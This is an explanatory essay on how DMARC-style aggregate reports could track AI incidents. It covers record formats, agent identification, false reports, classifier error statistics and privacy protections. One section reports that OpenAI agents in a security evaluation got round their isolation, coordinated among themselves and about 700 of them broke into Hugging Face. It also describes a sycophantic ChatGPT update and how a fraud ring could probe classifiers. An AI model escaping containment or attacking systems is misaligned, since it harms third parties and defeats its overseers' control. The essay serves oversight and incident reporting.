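In August 2018, criminals tried to send more than 200,000 emails in the name of a British airport. The messages asked people to pay a fee to receive a larger refund, according to BBC's *Airport email scam thwarted by UK's cyber-defender NCSC*. HSToday reports that the NCSC's automated system detected the suspicious sender domain, a nonexistent gov.uk name, and that mail providers never delivered the messages. The agency had begun work that year on a technique it called "synthetic DMARC", which ITPro's *NCSC hails successful proprietary anti-phishing technique* describes as a defence against phishing. DMARC may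 therefore have helped to stop the campaign, but neither the BBC nor HSToday says that daily counts led to its discovery.

In *How DMARC Analytics Helps in Detecting Domain Spoofing + Case Study*, GlockApps, which sells DMARC analysis, describes an unnamed client whose rate of spam complaints jumped from zero to 7.5% on 26 March 2025. The client had sent no unusual mail and found nothing suspicious in its server logs, so GlockApps looked for the cause in the DMARC data. If the account is accurate, the reports helped to explain an attack that recipients' complaints had already revealed.

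Afnic describes a forged message, sent in the name of a .fr domain, that asked tenants for proof that they had paid their November rent and whether they had received new bank details. The domain's owner knew nothing about it. The domain had no DMARC record, and the owner could not have requested reports because the resale platform where it was for sale controlled its DNS entries.

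## What a DMARC-style report on AI incidents would contain

An AI company that wanted to copy DMARC could find a counterpart for nearly every part of an aggregate report, though some fit much better than others:

| In a DMARC report | In an AI report | Where the match is weak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Message | Conversation, or one action by an agent | One scam may run through many conversations |
| SPF, DKIM and alignment checks | A classifier, or a rule such as "no access to files outside this folder" | Each company writes its own |
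| Server's IP address | An account, a group of linked accounts, a business customer or an agent's identity | Other companies usually can't recognise it |
| Domain owner's policy | The AI company's usage policy | The company that enforces the policy also wrote it |
| Action: none, quarantine or reject | Refusal, warning or ban | A refusal applies to a request, a ban to an account |
| Reason for departing from the policy | An exemption, for example for an approved security researcher | No outsider's policy to depart from |

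The meaning of the reported actions depends partly on who writes the policy. A bank publishes its DMARC policy, a separate company applies it, and the report shows where that company's actions differed from the policy. An AI company writes its own usage policy, enforces it and would then report on the enforcement, so it could report fewer enforcement actions by prohibiting less.

### A sample record

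One record in such a report might look like this. The company, the figures and the format are fictional.

```
reporter:           Example AI
period:             1 June 2026, 00:00 to 24:00 UTC
model version:      example-model 4.1
incident category:  fraud, impersonating a bank
unit:               conversation
detection method:   classifier "fraud-text", version 7.2
items examined:     2,400,000
items flagged:      1,800
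items reviewed:     300 (random sample of flagged items)
items confirmed:    210
source:             460 accounts; largest linked group has
                    35 accounts and 900 flags
action taken:       1,250 refused, 300 warned, 250 none;
                    42 accounts banned
```

Example AI flagged 75 of every 100,000 conversations. Its reviewers confirmed 70% of the sample, which suggests that about 1,260 of the 1,800 flagged conversations were real attempts at fraud. Without the two review lines, a reader might assume all 1,800 were real. The record doesn't show how many attempts the classifier missed.

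The source line provides some of the information that server addresses provide in a DMARC report. Half the flags came from 35 accounts that the company believes belong together, which suggests one organised operation. But the company keeps its evidence for linking the accounts, such as a shared payment card, private, so a regulator couldn't tell from the record whether the same people were also using a rival's chatbot.

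DMARC's format has an optional field for the name and version of the software that generated the report. Brotman includes it so that recipients know where to report bugs. In an AI record, the classifier's version is essential. If flags rose from 1,800 to 3,000 on the day version 7.3 replaced version 7.2, the new classifier would be a likelier cause than a sudden rise in fraud. Adding Example AI's total to a rival's requires similar caution, because the two companies may use different classifiers.

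### Existing formats for AI incidents

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) states that no standards exist for AI incidents. There are published schemas, however, including one that the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, designed for use across countries. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out this schema, which has 29 fields for describing a single incident. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection to the incident, the submitter's details, supporting material, severity and type of harm.

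The schema makes the date, the country, the name of the AI system and the company behind it optional. A valid form could describe an incident without giving its date or naming the system, so nobody could place it in a daily table. The schema also has no field for the number of items examined, so nobody could calculate a rate from the forms.

The fixed lists in the OECD's form would be more useful. An aggregate report could use its categories of harm, its industries or its levels of autonomy, which range from systems that only support a human to systems that act without one. But the form allows several types of harm per incident. A scam that costs someone their savings and leaves them distressed causes both economic and psychological harm, so adding up the categories would count it twice.

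Under the OECD's definitions, an "incident" requires actual harm, while an event that could plausibly lead to harm is a "hazard". The 1,250 refusals in the sample record would be hazards at most. Example AI can't know whether the other 550 flagged conversations led to a loss, because any victim was outside the conversation. Like a DMARC report, a report of this kind would mostly count attempts, though a regulator may want to know how many caused harm.

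*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) drew on 23 experts and found no standard for reporting security incidents involving AI agents. Its advice on privacy is close to DMARC's approach. It recommends that standardised reports avoid narrative text and use categories broad enough that each contains a sufficient number of reports. It also discusses publishing reports only in aggregate.

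Investigators need far more information than a count to understand what an agent did, including its messages, its reasoning, changes to its memory, the tools it used and the person or agent that gave it the task. An agent works in many steps, and every component may behave as designed while the combination causes harm. Suppose an agent opens a customer's file, summarises it and posts the summary on a public page. A rule that checks one action at a time might allow all three actions, so the leak would not be counted.

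Even naming the action takes interpretation. A log may record only that an agent clicked a certain part of a web page, while a useful report would record that the agent approved a payment.

Companies can't easily share the detailed logs either. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that there is no dedicated, secure infrastructure for comprehensive incident reporting, which makes sensitive data such as an agent's written reasoning hard to pass between organisations. Counts would be much easier to share but would leave out most of what investigators need.

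### One attack or 700?

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found a way to communicate. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents took part in the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

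A report could count this as one incident, because it was one coordinated attack on one company. It could also count 700 agents, or thousands of separate actions. The OECD's definition doesn't determine which count to use, because an incident can be an "event, circumstance or series of events".

The choice of unit affects rates as well as totals. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the share that joined the attack was a few per cent at most. If the unit were a whole evaluation, the rate for this one would be 100%. The simplest remedy is to give counts in more than one unit, as in "one operation, 700 agents", and to count the items examined in the same unit as the items flagged.

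A receiver checks each email when it arrives, but an agent's attack can last for days. A daily report might count the attack once, on the day it began, or once for every day it continued. The company may also discover the attack much later, after reporting zero incidents for those days.

DMARC's format has only a crude way to replace a report. Brotman requires a receiver that resends a report to use the same file name, which lets the recipient either overwrite the old data or discard the second copy. With AI incidents, a recipient that discarded the second copy could lose the version that includes the attack. Each report would therefore need a revision number, and the format would need a rule that the latest version counts.

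Agreeing on categories is hard even within one investigation. Wijk and colleagues sorted the agents' messages with a classifier, then merged two categories because the classifier was especially unreliable at telling them apart.

### Who reports to whom

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that existing proposals differ in their goals and designs, and sometimes conflict. One basic difference is who reports on whose conduct.

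When a developer reports to a regulator, as in the sample record, it describes its own product. It often has the fullest logs, but it may also prefer a low count. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) suggest that laws could let companies anonymise and aggregate reports, so that nobody suffers for looking for problems. But they don't want regulators to rely on totals alone, and they also call for more detail than existing laws require and for powers to investigate.

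An operator can report to the developer whose model it uses. Matias and Zhang recommend reporting across the whole supply chain, partly because developers can't easily observe incidents involving open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If a clinic runs such a model on its own computers, the developer will have no record of a dangerous answer to a patient. The clinic knows which developer to tell because it chose the model. But it would be reporting a failure of its own service, and perhaps its own setup mistake.

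Like a mail receiver, a website that reports to the developer of a visiting agent sees traffic in another company's name and can tell that company about events it might otherwise miss. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that passes infectious code to another agent. The company that deployed the first agent wouldn't see what happened to the second. They add that when someone runs an agent on their own computer, no intermediary can monitor it, so reports from the parties it interacts with could help fill the gap.

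Suppose shop.example receives 40,000 requests in a day from agents belonging to agentco.example, and 800 of those requests are attempts to open other customers' orders. The shop can report both numbers, and the developer can calculate the rate of such attempts. The report can't expose users' conversations with the agents, because the shop never had them.

The shop can also use fairly mechanical rules. Two websites would probably agree on whether an agent requested a page it had no permission to open, much as two mail receivers agree on whether a signature is valid. This makes the websites' counts easier to combine than two AI companies' counts of fraud.

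But the shop sees only the agent's requests, so it can't tell whether the user asked for the other customers' orders, the agent malfunctioned, or a malicious web page gave the agent new instructions. Websites would also miss most harm that occurs within a conversation, such as bad medical advice. Their reports could add to what developers disclose but couldn't replace it.

The Hugging Face attack shows why an outside party's report is valuable and why it can be hard to know where to send it. According to Arnold and Llerena, Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. OpenAI did not reveal until 21 July that its own agents were responsible. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, notes that the public learned of recent incidents partly from breached companies. The brief recommends that regulators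 require more reliable ways to attribute agents' actions.

### How a website could identify an agent

Many agents identify themselves by IP address or through the "User-Agent" line, a piece of text in which a program names itself to a website. Anyone can copy that text, and an IP address may belong to a cloud company that rents it out. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, propose a method that works much like DKIM:

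1. The company behind the agent publishes a public key at a web address, such as one at agentco.example.
2. The agent signs each request with the matching private key and includes the web address.
3. The website fetches the public key from that address and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the website can log the request under agentco.example.

Websites could then group their logs by signer, a use the draft lists, and produce daily counts with little extra work. An IETF working group has adopted the proposal, but Meunier and Major's September 2026 version is still a draft.

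DMARC also needs an address for reports. The nearest equivalent is in a related draft by Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, which describes a public file about an agent. One optional field holds contact addresses, such as "bot-support@example.com". A website could write to that address, but the field isn't specifically for reports and has no set format for them. The draft would also create a public register of additional fields, so a later specification could add a dedicated reporting address.

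A valid signature shows only that someone with agentco's key signed the request, not who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether it had permission to act. Under the draft's minimum requirements, anyone who observes a signed request can reuse its signature at the same website until it expires, and the recommended limit is 24 hours. Even an honest website could therefore blame agentco for requests that someone else sent.

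A DMARC-style report would need a separate line for requests with failed signatures. In DMARC, failures are often the most useful rows because they show a domain owner who else is using its name. Meunier and Major forbid websites to attribute a request to a web address when they can't connect the signing key to it. This protects agentco from blame, but agentco would still benefit from knowing that 8,000 requests had falsely used its name.

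The signature also wouldn't normally show which customer's agent had misbehaved. Meunier and Major warn against keys tied to individual people, because websites could use them for tracking. If agentco had a million users, it could do little with a daily total of 800 suspicious requests.

Chan and colleagues propose an identifier for each "instance" of an agent, meaning the agent as it runs for one user. They also propose linking agents to a legally identifiable person or company, whose identity only authorised parties could see. An instance identifier would let agentco find the customer, but it would also give that customer their own row in the website's table. DMARC mostly avoids this because a mail server usually handles many people's messages.

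None of this would reliably identify an agent whose operator wants to hide. Signing is voluntary, and an operator can abandon one web address and set up another. Meunier and Major state that a website learns nothing about the sender from an unsigned request. The agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't supposed to have internet access, so OpenAI would have had little reason to give them signing keys. Signatures would help most with accidents, and with misuse by customers of companies that cooperate.

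### False reports and clues for attackers

Brotman's warning that an attacker could submit false reports in large volume also applies to AI. A regulator that hears from a dozen developers can verify each of them, but a developer that accepts reports from any website can't easily verify the senders, because a forger can register a domain and send properly authenticated reports from it. A rival might do this to make an agent look dangerous. Chan and colleagues also warn that attackers could use false reports to distract regulators from real incidents, and that agents will get better at writing convincing false reports.

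Signed requests could provide some protection that DMARC lacks. If shop.example reports 800 attempts to open private orders, agentco could ask for a few of the signed requests and check them against its own key. But the draft only requires the signature to cover the website's name, not the page requested, so a dishonest shop could take a signature from an innocent request and attach it to an invented one. The signatures could settle a dispute only if agents also signed the page address and a digest of any content they sent.

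People can also use false reports to extract information from published totals, as Pustozerova and colleagues point out. Suppose a regulator publishes a category only when it contains at least five reports. A company that wants to know whether a competitor has had an incident could file four false reports. If the category then appears, somebody else has filed a genuine one.

The sample record would also help a fraud ring test its methods. Suppose Example AI publishes its figures by country, and one small country normally has five flags a day. The ring runs 200 conversations there with new wording, and the next table shows 25 flags. The 20 extra flags suggest that the classifier missed about 90% of the ring's conversations. The ring could already see the chatbot's refusals, but the table also counts flags that had no visible effect. When the classifier's version number changed, the ring would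 know to test again.

Regulators need that version number to interpret the counts, so leaving it out would be a poor solution. A company could give regulators the full record and publish a less specific version some weeks later. This wouldn't stop every evasion. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that attackers who know how a reporting scheme works may design attacks that never appear in the reports.

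A website has less control over who reads its reports, because the company behind an agent may be the attacker. Such a company could publish a contact address and collect reports from every site it probed to learn which of its actions each site had noticed. DMARC limits a similar risk from spammers by reporting the results of public checks and discouraging receivers from disclosing what their spam filters did. Websites could likewise report only requests that broke published rules, such as those in robots.txt, a file that lists pages automated visitors should avoid. The counts would omit anything that only a site's private defences had caught, including some of the most skilful attacks, so the site would need another way to report those.

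## Which patterns of abuse counts can reveal: the statistics

Suppose an AI company handles 100 million conversations a day, and 10,000 of them are abusive. Its classifier catches 90% of the abusive conversations and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones. The day's results look like this:

| | Conversations | Flags |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abusive | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Harmless | 99,990,000 | 99,990 |
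| Total | 100,000,000 | 108,990 |

Only about 8% of the flags are real abuse. The company would report nearly eleven times as many flags as there were abusive conversations, and its classifier would still have missed 1,000 of those conversations.

Most of the flags are wrong because abuse is so rare. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a study of tools that predict violence, gives a general rule. For at least half the flags to be right, a classifier must be at least N times as likely to flag an abusive conversation as a harmless one, where N is the number of harmless conversations for each abusive one. Here the classifier is 900 times as likely (90% divided by 0.1%), but there are 9,999 harmless conversations for each abusive one. For half the flags to be right while still catching 90% of abuse, the company would have to cut its false-positive rate to 0.009%.

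### Correcting the count

A company that knows how often its classifier errs can estimate the amount of abuse from the number of flags. Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published the method in 1978 for medical screening tests. It uses the classifier's sensitivity, the share of abusive conversations it flags (here 0.9), and its specificity, the share of harmless conversations it doesn't flag (here 0.999). Specificity is one minus the false-positive rate.

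Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive the formula in two steps. The flags consist of abuse that the classifier caught and harmless conversations that it misjudged:

`flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)`

Solving for the true rate gives:

`true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)`

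In the example, the flagged share is 0.0010899. The numerator is 0.0000899 and the denominator is 0.899, so the correction gives exactly the true rate of 0.0001, or 10,000 conversations in 100 million.

Suppose the false-positive rate is really 0.11%, one more mistake in every 10,000 harmless conversations. The classifier then produces 118,989 flags. If the company still puts 0.1% into the formula, it gets about 21,100 abusive conversations, more than double the true number. If the real rate is instead 0.09%, the formula gives about minus 1,100. Edwards and colleagues explain that an impossible answer like this shows that the assumed error rates don't fit the data. The estimate of 21,100 is equally far off, but the company could easily miss the error because the number is plausible.

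Pinterest has faced the same problem when measuring how often its users see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe the company's system, in which a language model labels a daily sample, in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. They find that for rare violations the false-positive rate matters far more than the share of violations missed. They apply the correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, and in the example above the false-positive rate is more than nine-tenths of the measured rate.

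To measure a false-positive rate of 0.1% to within 0.01 percentage points, reviewers would need to check about 384,000 harmless conversations. Even then, the corrected estimate could be off by about 11,000 in either direction, which is more than the amount of abuse it is meant to measure.

Medicine has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Edwards and colleagues corrected the results of a rapid HIV test among 225 pregnant participants in East Africa. Twelve tested positive, or 5.3%, and the correction reduced the estimate to 2.4%. But the standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, was 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty arose because the study of the test's specificity included only 32 people without HIV.

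A regulator might settle for knowing whether abuse is below some limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) developed a test for this that allows for uncertainty about the classifier's error rates. Suppose the limit is 20,000 abusive conversations a day, twice the true number, and reviewers have checked 100,000 harmless conversations. With the usual 5% risk of wrongly passing a company, the company would need fewer than about 101,500 flags to pass. It has 108,990, so it would probably fail despite being well within the limit. Feng and colleagues also found that in practice every method they tried did worse than a test with perfectly known error rates.

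### Reviewing a sample of flags

Reviewing a random sample of the flags takes much less work. If reviewers read 1,000 flagged conversations, they should confirm about 83, which suggests about 9,000 real cases among the 108,990 flags, with a margin of about 1,900 either way. If the false-positive rate rises to 0.11%, there will be 118,989 flags, but reviewers will confirm only about 76 in 1,000, so the estimate will still be about 9,000. Sampling therefore avoids the error that made the correction formula unreliable, and it doesn't require measuring the false-positive rate.

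Abuse counts don't show how much abuse the classifier missed. The 1,000 missed conversations are among 99.9 million that it did not flag, so a reviewer reading unflagged conversations at random would find about one missed case in every 100,000.

Pinterest reduces this problem by using a separate model to score each item for risk and sampling high-scoring items more often. It then gives those items less weight in the total, so an item that was ten times as likely to be picked counts for a tenth as much. Dobi and colleagues report that this put six to eleven times as many violations into samples of the same size. However, in their simulation, the most extreme weighting made the margin of error 2.9 times as wide as a moderate one did, because a few unlikely picks with enormous weights dominated the result. Abuse with a low risk score also remains very hard to find.

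Pinterest's approach has another advantage for incident reporting. The company estimates violations from its own random sample, not from what its enforcement systems catch, so stricter enforcement doesn't by itself raise the figure. An AI company that measured abuse this way wouldn't look worse just because it searched harder. But Pinterest keeps the absolute levels for sensitive policies confidential.

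A low count from a weak classifier means very little. *Catching One in Five* (2026) estimates that AI judges checking the work of customer-transaction agents catch roughly 20% of problems. If such a judge flags 10% of the work, the true share with problems could be 29% to 56%. The study presents that range as an illustration, because it measured the 20% on a different unit from the flags. Its firmer finding is that in one case where the judge flagged nothing, the zero gave no useful information about the true rate, because the correction formula had nothing to scale up.

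### A campaign that doubles the abuse

Suppose a fraud ring opens 200 accounts and makes 50 abusive requests from each in one day. Its 10,000 requests double the day's abuse. The classifier flags 9,000 of them, which raises the day's flags by about 8%, from 108,990 to 117,990.

Whether anyone notices depends on how much the total normally varies. If its standard deviation is 5%, a total this high would occur by chance on about 18 days a year. Random classifier error would cause only about 0.3% variation. The rest would come from changes in what people talk about, such as at the start of a school term, or in how the classifier handles what they say. Dobi and colleagues likewise found that in many policy areas, shifting topics and labelling quality cause more daily variation than sampling does.

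As with DMARC's failure rates, dividing the number of flags by the number of conversations removes the part of this variation caused by changes in traffic.

A longer campaign is easier to detect because daily ups and downs partly cancel out. By Dobi and colleagues' formula for comparing two weeks, a company whose total varies by 5% a day could reliably detect a lasting rise of about 7.5%. The ring's 8% rise would just exceed that if it lasted all week. Dobi and colleagues call their formula a best case, since unusual days often come in runs.

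Reviewing a sample of flags can reveal the campaign faster. On the day of the campaign, 18,000 of the 117,990 flags are real, so reviewers would confirm about 153 in a sample of 1,000 instead of the usual 83. That difference is hard to explain by chance, though the company would need to know how much the confirmed share normally varies.

Larger surges appear even in the raw total. If a trick for bypassing the model's safeguards spread online and abuse rose tenfold, flags would rise by about 74%.

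### The same campaign in a table of 1,000 cells

Splitting the total into cells can make a small campaign obvious. Suppose the company divides its flags by country and type of abuse into 1,000 equal cells, with about 109 flags in each. The result depends on how widely the ring spreads its requests:

| Where the 9,000 extra flags fall | Usual count | Count during the campaign |
| --- | --- | --- |
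| The company's total | 108,990 | 117,990 |
| One cell | 109 | 9,109 |
| 100 cells | 109 each | 199 each |
| All 1,000 cells | 109 each | 118 each |

A reader can spot a cell that jumps from 109 to 9,109 without statistics. For smaller jumps, the alarm level has to account for the number of cells, since some will always be high by chance. If chance were the only source of variation, an alarm set at 160 flags would produce about one false alarm a year across the whole table. The ring would trigger it with about 60 requests in a single cell.

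Real counts also follow seasons and trends, which makes alarms less reliable. Bédubourg and Le Strat (2017), in *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks*, tested 21 alarm methods on simulated weekly disease counts, so they knew when each outbreak had begun. One method gave false alarms in 1% of the weeks without an outbreak but detected only 43% of outbreaks. Another detected 81%, with false alarms in 9.4% of the weeks without an outbreak. In a table of 1,000 cells, the first method would give about 10 false alarms a week and the second about 94. A regulator that had only counts would need to go back to the company to investigate each one.

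Some campaigns raise several cells slightly, none of them enough to cause alarm on its own. Donoho and Kipnis (2020), in *Higher Criticism to Compare Two Large Frequency Tables*, study a test that looks for too many moderately unusual cells, and name public health surveillance as one use. They also calculate the limit below which the test stops working. Applied to this table, their formula suggests that comparing two days could detect about 55 extra flags in one cell, or about 27 in each of six cells. Below that limit, no test based on the same cell-by-cell comparisons would do much better than guessing. These figures are rough because the result is exact only for extremely large tables.

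A ring that spreads its requests over every cell is harder still to detect. Each cell rises from 109 to 118, which looks the same as a day when the overall flag rate was 8% higher. More cells would not help, and they would make the counts smaller. Small counts are more likely to identify someone or to need added noise for privacy.

The choice of columns therefore matters as much as the number of cells. Each of the ring's accounts makes 50 requests and collects about 45 flags, while a harmless account with 50 conversations a day would average one flag every 20 days. If the company reported how many accounts had ten or more flags, that figure would jump by about 200, wherever the ring's accounts were, and the report wouldn't have to name any of them. Some harmless users, such as crime novelists, would also be flagged repeatedly, but the usual figure would already include them. The ring could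 avoid this measure by making one request from each of 10,000 accounts, but it would then have to run far more accounts.

### Campaigns split between companies

A ring can also split its work across companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that attackers rarely use only one platform and may use different AI models at different stages of their work.

Suppose three companies, each like the one in the example, receive a third of the ring's requests. Each gets 3,000 extra flags, a rise of less than 3%. Together, they get 9,000 extra flags on a base of about 327,000, which is still a rise of less than 3%.

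Adding matching cells across companies is more useful. Suppose a smaller campaign produces 30 extra flags in the same cell at each of three companies, raising it from 109 to 139. Three or four cells in each company's table would reach that level on an ordinary day, so nobody would investigate. Together, the three cells rise from 327 to 417, and a rise that large would happen by chance somewhere in the combined table only about once in several years. Country and type of abuse would then help link counts from different companies, as a server's address links reports in DMARC, provided that the companies define their categories alike and their classifiers behave similarly.

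Attackers who use different models for different tasks would defeat this. According to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), OpenAI banned a Russia-based influence operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts, apparently for another company's video model. OpenAI might count those requests as an influence operation, while the video company might see only requests for harmless clips. The same article reports that OpenAI confirmed it had disrupted an actor that Anthropic later described in a threat report. Matching totals alone would not have shown that both companies had seen the same actor, since many actors can produce similar numbers.

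### New classifiers and new models

Even a slightly more sensitive version of the classifier can produce what looks like a rise in abuse. Raising the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.11% added 9,999 flags, more than the fraud ring did.

In a well-known example, China's count of COVID-19 cases rose by more than 15,000 on 12 February 2020 because the authorities had begun to include clinically diagnosed mild cases, according to *Review of Burden, Clinical Definitions, and Management of COVID-19 Cases*. *Using Reports of Symptoms and Diagnoses on Social Media* found that China issued seven editions of its diagnostic criteria during the period it studied. Only the fifth, which Hubei province began to apply that day, appeared to cause an abrupt change. The researchers could adjust for it because they knew the date and the new rule.

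Besides publishing the classifier's version, an AI company could run the old and new versions on the same conversations for a week. If version 7.2 flags 109,000 of one day's conversations and version 7.3 flags 119,000, the difference is due to the classifier, and readers can use it to join the two series of counts.

A classifier's error rate can change even when its version number doesn't. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) warns that a classifier may give poor estimates when its input differs from its training data. During tax season, for example, a fraud classifier might wrongly flag many genuine questions about refunds. When Pinterest's figures jump, the company relabels the same items and has experts check the ones that most affect the total before it accepts the change as real.

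Counts work well for comparing two versions of an AI model if the company assigns users to them at random, because weekends and news events then affect both versions equally. With 50 million conversations each, both versions would normally get about 54,500 flags, and the two counts would rarely differ by more than about 1.2% by chance. If one version attracted twice as much abuse, it would get about 8% more flags, a difference far too large to be chance.

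But the comparison assumes that the classifier makes the same mistakes on both models. If the newer model tends to mention crimes when it refuses a request, the classifier may flag more of its harmless conversations. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how misleading this assumption can be. Fiedler used AI judges to compare how accurately two language models answered test questions, and corrected their verdicts using one set of error rates for both models. On biology questions, the judges assessed one model's answers much more accurately than the other's, and one corrected comparison ranked the models in the wrong order with high confidence. Reviewing a separate sample of flags for each version would guard against this.

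### Patterns that counts miss

A single serious incident can be lost among false flags. Suppose one conversation out of 100 million a day gives someone real help with a biological weapon. A classifier that caught 90% of such conversations could wrongly flag no more than about one in 111 million harmless ones if half its flags were to be right. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the real case, if flagged, would be among about 100,000 false ones. Even if the company found it, the table would show a count of one, the same as for a trivial case in that category.

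Researchers have begun to estimate how often such events should occur without waiting for them to happen. *PosteriorBench* (2026) points out that a behaviour too rare to appear in testing can still occur after release, when people use the model far more often and in more varied ways. It tests methods for finding likely examples of a chosen behaviour, such as unexpectedly switching languages, without sampling ordinary answers until one appears.

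*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate the chance of a harmful answer. The method samples answers from a deliberately unsafe model, which produces harmful ones much more often, and weights each answer by how much less likely the original model would be to give it. In the paper's tests, ordinary models also gave harmful answers to many questions if asked often enough, even without attempts to bypass their safeguards.

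Such estimates could be used to check reported counts. If testing suggests a model gives one dangerous answer in ten million, and the company reports none day after day from 100 million similar conversations, its classifier is probably missing them. The method depends on testers choosing questions like those real users ask, and it can't predict how many users will set out to cause harm.

Counts also miss harms that have no category. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT so eager to please that it validated users' doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that none of its pre-release evaluations specifically tracked this behaviour. Test scores and feedback from a small group of users looked good, but some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. OpenAI relied on the figures and launched the update,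 then began to withdraw it within days. A daily table of fraud, hacking and self-harm flags might also have shown nothing unusual.

Some abuse is invisible in any single conversation. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks Anthropic's model Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A classifier that judges each request separately would find nothing to flag, so it would count zero incidents however large the click farm grew.

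Anthropic had a model summarise each interaction and then summarise the summaries, usually for one user at a time. The system could then recognise a pattern across many requests and refer it to a human reviewer. It also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, even though its instructions had not specifically mentioned such attempts. A company that discovers a new harm this way can add a category and start counting it, but the discovery depends on access to what users wrote.

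Even when a rise in one cell is large and real, the counts don't show its cause. If fraud flags in one country jump from 109 to 9,109, the cause might be a criminal ring, a popular video showing how to bypass the safeguards, or a bank training its staff to recognise scams. A regulator would respond differently to each, and reading a handful of the conversations would probably be enough to tell them apart.

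## How well counts protect users: privacy theory and tests

Brotman says that DMARC's aggregate reports contain no personal information, but other parts of the same standard conflict with this. Brotman calls some reports "privacy sensitive" and warns that recipients could use the reports for traffic analysis. This means learning from who contacts whom, and when, without reading any messages. If a domain's owner hasn't published a DMARC record, reports about the domain can go to the organisation that runs its suffix, such as .com, provided that organisation has asked for them. Brotman adds that such leaks could contribute to "pervasive surveillance".

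Suppose Anna runs a mail server at home that only she uses, and has never published a DMARC record. On 3 June she writes one email to a small fertility clinic that runs its own mail system and sends reports. The operator of her domain's suffix receives a report with the clinic's name at the top and a row listing her server's IP address, her domain and a count of one. The row contains no message text or email address, but the operator now knows that Anna wrote to a fertility clinic that day. Brotman requires a record for every reported server and sets no minimum count. Most rows reveal less than Anna's only because most servers have more than one user.

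### Small cells and subtraction

A table of AI incidents can expose people in the same way. In *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), Anthropic reports that it analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.002% contained requests that broke its election rules, which is about five conversations if the percentage refers to the whole sample. A national total of five identifies nobody, but if Anthropic split it by state and type of violation, most nonzero cells would probably contain a single conversation. If one of those conversations were listed under Wyoming, a reader who knew of only one campaign office there that used Claude might guess that it came from that office.

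Large counts can also reveal information about individuals if two tables overlap. Suppose an AI company reports 112 self-harm flags in a county on one day, then gives a researcher a table for the same county and day that excludes school accounts and totals 111. The difference shows that one flag came from a school account. If only one small school in the county uses the chatbot, its teachers may be able to work out which pupil it was. Such overlaps could easily arise if a regulator, a state prosecutor and a university each asked for their own breakdown.

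### Minimum cell sizes

The simplest defence is to withhold any cell below a minimum, such as ten accounts. The minimum has to apply to accounts as well as conversations, because one person can have ten conversations in an evening.

Readers can sometimes recover a withheld cell by elimination. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. The one remaining conversation must show high frustration, even if the company withholds that cell. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person or group. A company could prevent this kind of recovery by withholding a second cell, but the table would be less useful.

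A minimum count would not have protected the pupil, since 112 and 111 are both far above any likely minimum. It would also remove the incidents a regulator most wants to know about, such as a single conversation about a biological weapon, so the company would have to report those some other way.

### Differential privacy

Minimum cell sizes work only if the company guesses correctly what else an attacker knows. Differential privacy doesn't depend on that guess. The company adds random noise to its counts, enough that any table it publishes would have been nearly as likely without one person's data:

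`probability of a table with Anna's data ≤ e^ε × probability of the same table without it`

The same limit applies with the two sides swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the promise, and a smaller ε means more privacy. Suppose an attacker already thinks there is a 10% chance that Anna's data is in the table:

| ε | Largest change in probability | The attacker's 10% can rise to at most |
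| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 23% |
| 5 | 148 times | 94% |
| 10 | 22,026 times | 99.96% |

Many systems also allow a tiny extra probability, δ (delta), on top of this limit.

A common way to keep the promise is to add Laplace noise:

1. The company works out the sensitivity, which is the most that one person can change the table. If it counts each account once at most, and each person has one account, the sensitivity is 1.
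2. It divides the sensitivity by ε to get the scale of the noise.
3. For each cell, it draws a random number that is most likely to be near zero. With a scale of 1, a value one step further from zero is 2.7 times less likely.
4. It adds the random number to the true count and publishes the result.

If Anna's flag raises a cell from 108 to 109, the probability that the company publishes any given figure changes by a factor of at most 2.7, the limit for an ε of 1.

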